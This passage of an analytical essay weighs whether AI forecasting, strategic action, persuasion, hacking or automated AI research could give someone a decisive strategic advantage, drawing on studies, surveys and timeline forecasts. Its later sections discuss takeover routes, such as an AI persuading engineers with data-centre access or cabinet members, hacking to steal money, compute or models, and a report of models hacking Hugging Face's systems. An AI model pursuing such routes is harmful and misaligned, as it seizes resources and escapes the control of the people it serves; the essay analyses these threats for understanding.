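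| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, the average chief executive of a large firm did better than about 80% of men, and the average doctor did better than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, who score about 3 standard deviations above average. They accept that firms might in theory do better with cleverer chief executives, but think companies that pay their chief executives so much would already have hired them.

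The comparison is between occupations, so it doesn't reveal whether a cleverer chief executive does better than a less clever one. Medical schools select students by examination, while boards also want experience, ambition, contacts and an ability to get on with people. Suppose companies picked the best 1 in 1,000 people by leadership ability, and that this ability had a correlation of 0.25 with test scores. The people they picked would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in leadership ability, but only

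$$0.25\times3.37\approx0.84$$

in test scores. This is almost exactly the Swedish figure, although in this example every extra point of test score still makes people better leaders on average. The data are therefore compatible with intelligence helping leaders all the way up, provided that other things matter more.

The results for the three groups of chief executives slightly favor the opposite conclusion. Average scores rise from 0.4 to 0.85 as firms get larger, and a larger firm involves more people, which is part of what Barak and Edelman mean by a long-term goal. But larger firms may attract better-qualified people, so this isn't strong evidence either.

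The choice of occupations is also debatable. Another reader pointed out that science often needs very long research programmes, citing Richard Hamilton, who outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, worry mostly about the next quarter. In a discussion on another site, Edelman agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point.

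Sotala cites an American study that followed exceptionally able young people for decades. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the most able quarter got tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4% of the least able quarter, and 7.5% held a patent, compared with 3.8%. So greater ability continues to improve results in research, even at levels well above those of most doctors and chief executives. Barak and Edelman could accept this, because they count research as short-term work.

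The Swedish scores suggest that most human organisations don't lack raw cognitive ability at the top. They provide little evidence about a machine that can read and remember every document in a company, because none of the conscripts tested could do that.

### A prediction that AI will not pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more testable claim in their 2025 essay. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human performance at both tasks is already close to the limit set by irreducible error.

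Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so it would be surprising if human brains were the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that he had misunderstood them. They attribute human ability to tools and knowledge, so they don't think biology limits it. They also don't regard the irreducible error as fixed. Better polling lowers it, and AI may help people make better use of the data.

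They think raw speed helps less in forecasting than in chess because forecasting calculations are fairly simple. Good data and training help much more, so they expect expert teams with simple tools to "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze".

The near-tie between Metaculus's professionals and the best bots in 2026 fits this prediction so far. But a near-tie would also occur if AI were overtaking humans and had just drawn level, so the next few years of results should be much more informative. The test will be fair only if the humans' tools are simple. If a team can consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy the forecaster's answer, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

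If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no state could get far ahead of a competent rival by forecasting world events better from the same information. A state might still gain a lot by collecting better information, or by having leaders who listen to forecasters when the rival's leaders don't.

### Simple models that nearly match the market

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) provide some of the best evidence that forecasting accuracy soon reaches diminishing returns. For American football, prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of a statistical model that used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. For films' box-office takings, the markets' error was about 6% smaller than that of a simple model based on the number of screens and Google search traffic. Daniel Reeves has recently argued from these results that AI forecasters may level off at or slightly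 above the human level.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) is Alexander's reply to Reeves. He points out that small percentages can hide useful gains. Adding the teams' records to a model that knew only about home advantage reduced its error by 0.8 points, and moving from that model to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's extra knowledge was thus worth half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are almost certainly points on the scoreboard. The typical errors are about 13 or 14 points, and a probability forecast for an evenly matched game has a typical error of nearly 50 percentage points.)

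He also argues that sport is a bad guide to politics because leagues work hard to keep it unpredictable. They use salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams, since few people would watch if the same side always won. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37% of the total. The markets still had only a small advantage, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points compared with 13.5 for the simple model.

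Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on politics. In the sports data, the market's forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.04 over guessing 50% on everything. On Metaculus, the professionals' forecasts improved it by 0.13 over the same baseline. So the football results don't set a ceiling for politics. But this comparison doesn't show how far anyone could surpass the professionals, because much of their improvement over guessing 50% comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

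Some distant questions may also be more predictable than a football game. Alexander suggests that somebody who understood AI and economics perfectly could know almost everything about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written and on how voters react to losing their jobs. But a perfect understanding of AI would still help far more with this question than with next Sunday's game, so events don't always become harder to predict the further away they are.

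### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to guess how accurate an ideal AI forecaster could be. He uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50. For each guess, he assumes that the ideal AI's lead over the best humans would resemble some earlier advance. He turns each score into an average confidence by imagining events that do happen and that a prediction market prices at 50%:

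| Earlier advance | Ideal AI's score | Average confidence in events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

The chess comparison uses handicaps. The best programs can now give a top human player an advantage worth about 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this up to 3 and equates it with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. Samotsvety scores 50 and the professionals 35, so adding three times the gap to Samotsvety's score would give 95 instead of his 85. He says he guessed some of the scores and relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. Samotsvety's score comes partly from a page the team uses to advertise itself.

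These percentages are easy to misread as trading edges. An average confidence of 54% in events that happen doesn't mean that the AI wins 54% of its bets. Let $q$ be the AI's probability for an event, and suppose that its forecasts are well calibrated and average 50%. Its average confidence in the events that happen is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}=0.5+2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

For this to equal 0.54, the variance must be 0.02, so the AI's estimates typically differ from the market's by about 14 percentage points. The AI's estimate might be 64% half the time and 36% the other half, and a bettor who followed it would win 64% of the time. Kelly's formula gives this bettor a growth rate of about 0.040 per bet, compared with 0.003 for someone who wins 54% of the time.

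The higher figure is also unrealistic as an estimate of earnings. It assumes an ideal forecaster, which doesn't exist, and a market that always prices events at 50%, has no fees and never reacts to the forecaster's trades. The table is mainly useful for showing how much informed guesses about the ceiling still differ. In the same simple example, an average confidence of 62% would let the bettor win about 75% of the time.

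Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far exceed the best humans and a 30% chance that it will plateau near their level. None of his three guesses implies near-certainty about individual events. A state whose forecaster was right 75% of the time, on questions where its rivals were right only half the time, would have a very valuable advantage. But the forecaster would still be wrong a quarter of the time, perhaps about whether a nuclear power would retaliate.

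### Why the limit need not be near human level

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but sees no reason to expect humans to be close to them. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy use limit how large our brains can be. Neither has anything to do with how predictable politics is, so it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just where better thinking no longer helps.

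He also points to how little people can hold in their heads. According to Klein's research, a person's mental simulation usually involves at most about three causes and six steps. One of Klein's experts predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He did fairly well, while less expert people named only two of these factors and built no model. His main mistake was about unemployment, which rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. An AI could include the government's caution as another cause, along with hundreds of others.

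People already use computer models with thousands of variables, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, but these models mostly handle one kind of subject at a time. A superforecaster in 2014 weighed Saudi Arabia's cash reserves, its social spending and American drilling before summing up the chance of a cut in oil production as "no-ish". Software that could combine such different considerations systematically might do better. But more variables also give a model more ways to be wrong, and political events happen too slowly and too rarely for anyone to correct it often.

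The superforecasters' record suggests that most people, at least, forecast far less accurately than is possible. According to the figures Sotala uses, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. (The 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues put the second figure at 60 days.) If errors doubled every 20 days, forecasting 200 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require information about a thousand times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage, and many of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. So either politics is much less chaotic than this, or the other forecasters made poor use of what they knew. Neither possibility shows how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

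The limits of prediction can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until better theories and instruments improved it, although chaos still limits it. An AI that improved the social sciences might likewise make politics more predictable, but it would need many years of observations to confirm its theories.

### Reacting instead of foreseeing

A strategist can sometimes succeed without seeing far ahead. Kahneman and Klein describe poker and warfare as fields where outcomes are very uncertain but skill reliably improves the odds. Nobody can plan a whole game of chess from the first move, but experts still beat novices because they respond better to each new position. Sotala thinks an AI could likewise outperform people without planning everything in advance, by learning from new situations and reacting to them faster than its opponents.

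In a chaotic world where errors double every period, reacting quickly can be far more useful than seeing far ahead. Suppose two rivals start with the same error $e_0$, and each can restore its error to that level by observing the situation again and changing course. If one does this every period, its error never exceeds $2e_0$. If the other does it every ten periods, its error reaches $2^{10}e_0$, or about 1,000 times the starting value. The slower rival would need starting information 512 times more precise to keep its error as small as the faster one's.

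This considerably weakens the argument from limits, because chaos hurts whoever is slower to respond. But some decisions, such as launching a nuclear strike, can't be corrected later, and new observations may take time to arrive however fast the AI thinks. Sotala concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no practical lower bound on how long it would take. That is much weaker support than evidence that it could happen so fast.

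People with AI tools can react quickly too, as Barak and Edelman would point out, so the advantage depends on reacting faster than rivals. It also disappears if every change must be approved by a committee that meets only once a month.

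## Strategic action, persuasion, hacking and AI research as rival candidates

Some people think strategic action is a better capability to watch for than prediction or general human-level intelligence. Others point to specialised skills such as hacking and AI research, which could become dangerous earlier. They reason that a perfect forecaster achieves nothing if the committee that gets its forecasts doesn't act on them, and that a system with general human-level intelligence may be no more effective than its owner's rivals.

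### Strategically superhuman agents

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), the forum user benwr thinks the agents to worry about are the strategically superhuman ones. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have the necessary skills in modelling people, winning them over and planning over years. benwr is especially afraid of attempts to build AI chief executives and AI presidents, because those jobs most obviously require these skills.

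An AI that beat the best human at everything would by definition beat them at strategy. But it would need many skills that have nothing to do with power, and some of these may be harder for AI than strategy is, so a superhuman strategist could come before AGI. Strategy could also conceivably lag behind other skills. An AI that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people mostly from old records, because living people would be too slow to take part in its training. It might become a brilliant engineer without ever becoming a superhuman strategist, though benwr finds this implausible.

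One commenter objected that the threshold moves. If managers use AI to plan, the best human groups become better at strategy, and an agent has to beat the managers together with their tools. AI could then become extremely powerful without ever crossing the threshold. benwr replied that human strategic ability has always changed, for example when the invention of crowdfunding gave people a new way to coordinate. In principle, people could stay safe by always keeping ahead of the AI. benwr doesn't have much hope for this, because an agent could copy most of the methods that make people better strategists, except changes to people themselves, such as brain implants or genetic enhancement.

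A decisive strategic advantage should be judged against rivals using whatever tools they have, so the standard moves as those tools improve. This makes it very hard to test whether an AI has reached the threshold. Researchers can compare an AI with unaided managers or debaters, and the AI may win easily, but nobody can run the same experiment against the world's best-run government and all its software.

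### What better strategy is worth

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, was the reader who brought up the agent on a laptop. He expects strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first, because their human competitors will also be using plenty of AI. But he doesn't think strategy is especially hard to automate. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he points out that the most trusted analysts and forecasters work mostly from public information, and that their advantage is careful analysis, which AI could learn to do.

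Gooen also thinks people overrate executives as strategists. Most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, he writes, and they got their jobs by being good at many things. If so, the Swedish test scores that Barak and Edelman rely on are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps with strategy.

A common reply is that AI improves fastest at tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics, and that nobody can check a ten-year strategy. Gooen answers that AI has also improved at the parts of programming that are hard to check, such as writing maintainable code. He suggests testing strategic ability through forecasts, through games such as *Civilization 5*, and by having an AI predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question over. The last test could bring an AI up to the experts' level but no further, because it rewards agreeing with them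 even when they are wrong.

Even so, Gooen expects better strategy to help surprisingly little. Conventional wisdom is often decent, and leaders who make terrible decisions have often ignored good advice out of stubbornness or a conflict of interest. He guesses that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might add only 0.5% to the growth of its profits. That figure is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right, strategic advice alone won't give anyone a decisive advantage.

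However, Gooen is writing about advisers, while benwr is writing about agents that act. A strategy could be worth far more in the hands of an agent that already controls the company's budget than in a report, because stubborn leaders can ignore an adviser but not such an agent.

### Authority and trust

Somebody must first give the agent control of the budget, and some people doubt that intelligence is a good way to get it. Few people would call Stalin one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, though he would be if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. Physicists are very good at abstract reasoning but don't run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and loses most of that power on leaving office without becoming any less intelligent.

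Intelligence may do more for a society than for the person who has it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire. If AI follows the same pattern, firms that run on AI will outcompete other firms by making better things more cheaply, and no single system will outthink everyone.

This argument shows that intelligence isn't enough for power, but not that it matters little. The most powerful people needn't be the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and luck matter too, but somebody with an IQ of 70 would be very unlikely to become president. The history of human rulers may also be a poor guide to AI, because the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with how much AI might one day differ from people.

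Another reply is that copies of an AI can form a society of their own, and may cooperate much more easily than people do. That would help them do what a large company does, but it wouldn't make anyone else obey them. To be obeyed, the AI needs other people's trust, and the best reason to think it could win that trust is that it can talk to every voter individually, which no human politician can do. How much that would achieve depends on how well AI understands and persuades people, and researchers have tested both.

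### Judging which ventures people will support

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether language models can predict which new products people will pay for. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, in the autumn of 2025, so nobody could look up the final totals. Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It saw every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Between them, 346 managers covered the same comparisons, judging three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

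A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. The last column shows how much money an evaluator's five favourite projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful ones raised:

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
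| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

(Csaszar and colleagues also say that the best investor got roughly 60% of pairs right, which doesn't match their own results.)

The gap between Gemini and the best investor looks large, but with only 30 projects it is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of three people, and luck plays a larger role when the winner comes from a larger group. In a second test on 26 other projects, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, though their correlations were slightly lower. We can therefore be fairly confident that good models beat ordinary managers at this task. It is much less certain that they beat the best investors, because the three investors tested had MBAs but are unlikely to be among the best in the world.

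The managers' 85% is odd for a group whose ranking was close to random. The explanation is that a few projects raised nearly all the money. The most successful one raised \$481,926. On average, five random picks would capture 18.9% of the top five's money, and the average project raised \$44,176, so the top five together raised about

$$\frac{5\times44{,}176}{0.189}\approx1.17\ \text{million dollars}.$$

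An evaluator who left out the most successful project would lose 41% of the available money. The managers ranked the big successes near the top but ordered the rest poorly, and an investor who followed their rankings would have made about as much money as one who followed the best models. A strategist's results also often depend on a few big decisions, so ranking options better on average may bring little extra power.

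When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from the best model, Gemini, with the best investor's, the result was worse than Gemini's alone, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.67. This counts slightly against Barak and Edelman's firm with a human chief executive, though merging two finished rankings is not much like a manager discussing a decision with an AI.

The experiment tests the ability to judge how people will react, which is one part of strategic action. The backers had no reason to outwit the forecaster, and no rival changed its plans in response to a prediction. Csaszar and colleagues want tests in which competitors and regulators react, since strategy differs most from forecasting when they do.

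### Persuading strangers

Social skill has been tested on a much larger scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In most of them, a participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics, do paid research beforehand and win up to £1,000.

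The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
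| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They probably improved a little, though the gain was too small to rule out luck. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came mostly from writing more. Its typical reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. So the AI didn't win by reading people better than a world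 champion does. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, which a real campaign team could do, so the gap might be smaller outside the experiment.

Persuasion also changed behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. The AI's effect was roughly three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

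These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

A lasting shift of about 2 points could still matter in a close election if a campaign could repeat it with millions of voters. Holding a 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people would take 2.3 million hours, or the work of about 5,800 full-time canvassers for ten weeks. A rich party could already hire that many people. It would find it much harder to get ten million voters to sit through the conversation, and the participants in the experiment were paid volunteers. An AI could save a campaign a lot of money on canvassers, but that would not make anyone answer its messages.

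Persuasion on this scale is far from enough for a decisive strategic advantage. It might work better as a way to gain other capabilities if an AI used it on a few people who control something important, such as engineers with access to a data centre or members of a cabinet. These people would be harder to reach than survey volunteers and would have more to lose by agreeing. The experiment provides little evidence about them, or about how an AI would fare against experienced negotiators.

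There is even less evidence on whether AI can plan and gather resources over years, because nobody has run an AI agent on one plan for that long. In companies, agents still depend heavily on people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for somebody to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. This doesn't prove that the agents couldn't manage alone, since the staff may simply want to keep control, but agents that depend on people this much aren't pursuing strategies of their own.

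### Hacking

An AI that can break into computers doesn't need to persuade their owners to give it access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this skill on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The AI has to find a weakness, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and take over its target. In 2026 the Institute found that the best systems could sometimes complete a long attack on a simulated company network, whereas earlier systems had got stuck partway. The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending them during the tests.

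Skill at long attacks can rise quickly because every step has to work. If an attack has 30 steps and the AI succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes only 4% of attacks. If its success rate per step rises to 98%, it completes 55%. An AI can therefore look harmless on long attacks until shortly before it becomes good at them. The change is less abrupt if the AI can retry failed steps.

AI hacking is no longer limited to simulations. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. An AI that can break into a defended company might steal money, computing power or a competitor's AI model without first having general human-level intelligence.

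Turning break-ins into lasting power is harder. Once a victim works out how the attacker got in, it can fix the weakness, and so can everyone else who uses the same software. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, if developers let them use the most capable models. To gain a decisive advantage from hacking alone, a state would have to disable its rivals' communications and weapons, including nuclear forces, at the same moment and keep them disabled. The crews of even a few missed submarines could still retaliate.

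Hacking is useful mainly as a route to other capabilities, as Bostrom's list of superpowers suggests. But stealing an AI model only lets the thief catch up with the developer, which still has the original and the people who know how to improve it.

### Measuring automated AI research

AI research may be the specialised skill most likely to lead to all the others, because a system good at it could help to build a better forecaster, persuader or hacker. Developers also have the most to gain from automating it, and Anthropic publishes figures on its own progress towards doing so.

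In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, but none has reached AL5.

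Anthropic worked out the 26% figure from internal records such as staff messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that developers may be using AI to grade AI's work. The rise since February is too large to be only a grading error, but the 26% could easily be off by a lot.

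A share of the work is also not a share of the progress. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their usual speed, the whole would go only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people still lead with AI's help.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the gain directly during eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast. It found that most of this came from AI assisting researchers rather than from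 AI working independently, which fits the calculation from Amdahl's law.

METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the index behind the estimate may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic could also censor the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Still, 1.9 is more believable than two larger figures based on employees' impressions and code output. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Neither figure measures how fast the models improve, and a team can write 8 times as much code without making 8 times as many discoveries.

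### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI research could lead to a decisive advantage much faster if each improvement caused a larger one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what this would require. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable AI with the same computers, and that AI then helps to find still better algorithms. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

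They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the process sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. This estimate is rough, and such reports can be much too optimistic, judging by the polls at Anthropic.

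A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Let $k$ be the strength of the loop, so that a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of $k$%, which leads to another of $k^2$%, and so on. If $k$ is less than 1, the total is

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, $k$ is the gain in productivity per point divided by the 15% needed. The estimate of 9% gives $k=0.6$, so in the long run each improvement is worth 2.5 times as much as it would be without the loop:

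| Gain in research productivity per point | Strength of the loop | Total effect of each improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 14% | 0.93 | 15 times |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | no limit |

A rise from 9% to 12% would double the total effect, so the exact figure matters a lot even if it never reaches 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising recently and don't rule out that the loop will soon start to sustain itself.

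The table assumes that $k$ stays the same, but it might not. Suppose training an AI has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could only double. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of rapid progress that stall until AI can help with the remaining bottlenecks. But a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips, which strengthens the loop.

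The strategic value of AI research depends on what the resulting systems can do. Bostrom expected that a system able to improve itself would acquire every other ability. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could fail. An AI might become superhuman at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results within hours, but improve much more slowly at practical work for which there is little training data. Dealing with governments and rival companies over many years is probably such work. A developer could then be far ahead in programming and mathematics without having a better strategist than anyone else. That lead might still give it a decisive advantage if it produced weapons or hacking tools that rivals couldn't counter, but the developer's human leaders would have to decide how to use them.

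## What each view implies for timelines

When AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage depends on which capability is decisive. People who think it is forecasting have reason to pay attention now, because AI forecasters roughly matched professionals in 2026. For general human-level intelligence, forecasts range from 2028 to after 2050, largely because forecasters define it differently. Nobody can name a date for superhuman strategic action, because the human standard rises whenever people get better tools. People who doubt that better thinking gives decisive power would watch for governments and companies giving AI control of budgets and weapons, which could happen long after AI becomes capable, or never.

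### The forecasting milestone came early

On the prediction view, the important date is when AI forecasts far better than professionals, because a rival could match a merely equal AI by hiring professionals. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up around the end of the year and lead by five points in mid-2027. Scott Alexander expects two more years of results to settle whether AI keeps improving or levels off near the best humans. If prediction is decisive, the critical date could come as early as 2027 or 2028, or never if AI levels off.

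Many forecasters had expected AI to take much longer to get this far:

| Who made the forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver, 2024 | Superhuman forecasting | 2039–2044 |
| Nate Silver, 2025 | Matching top human forecasters | 2035–2040 |
| Tyler Cowen, 2025 | Matching top human forecasters | 2026–2027 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | Passing its professionals | mid-2027 |
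| Superforecasters, February 2026 | Beating superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 |
| AI experts, February 2026 | Beating superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 |
| The public, February 2026 | Beating superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2033 |

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) quotes Nate Silver, a well-known election forecaster, as saying that superhuman forecasting was "15 or 20" years away. That could still be right, because nobody has shown that AI is clearly better than the best humans at forecasting. Silver later expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Silver's later estimate looks about ten years too long.

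Metaculus (2026) projected that ordinary models, all given the same prompt, would pass the site's human crowd by April. In May they were still only approaching it, so the projection was slightly too optimistic. It would have been too pessimistic for the best scaffolded bots, which nearly tied with the professionals in a contest that had already started when Metaculus published its projection.

The last three rows come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many respondents who gave early dates didn't think the milestone would mean much. One noted that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI. The Institute announced probable parity only five months later. Parity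 falls short of beating the superforecasters, but it is much closer than most people expected AI to be in 2026.

Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that this was probably true at the time but no longer is. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights, and changed his mind partly because they began solving open problems in mathematics. The weaknesses of the models he tested were a poor guide to what AI could do a year later.

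### Five dates for five different things

Forecasts of general human-level intelligence differ partly because they are about different systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Metaculus has two questions on general AI, with more specific tests. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines that system by what a company would do with it.

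| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes a Turing test, solves language puzzles, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
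| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes a tougher two-hour Turing test, does well on broad exam and programming questions, and can assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | mid-2028 |

(In a Turing test, judges talk to a machine and to people and try to tell which is which. The Metaculus dates are from July 2026.)

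The Institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People often drop the assumption when they quote the 2050 date. Without it, the chance by 2050 is about $0.8\times0.5=40\%$. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date would be around 2057. These estimates are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

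The panel's date is also a late estimate of when AI could give a strategic advantage. A developer seeking to dominate its rivals could keep its best system to itself, so it might have the advantage years before anyone could buy such a system. A government in a hurry might pay fifty times the cost of human labour. The system in the panel's forecast also has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation, while the copyable worker only has to be about as good as a competent professional.

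Metaculus's questions are easier to settle, but their criteria are further from the capabilities that would confer power. A system could meet the weaker standard and still be unable to run an office for a week. The stronger standard requires assembling a model car, so a system that could automate nearly all of science could fail it for lack of manual dexterity.

The Automated Coder might be useless at negotiating or running a factory, so it isn't general intelligence. It matters for the generality view only if automated programming soon leads to automated AI research and then to the automation of everything else. The project's separate milestone for general intelligence is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 don't directly contradict each other. The two groups could agree on when AI will replace programmers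 and disagree about how long automating the rest will take.

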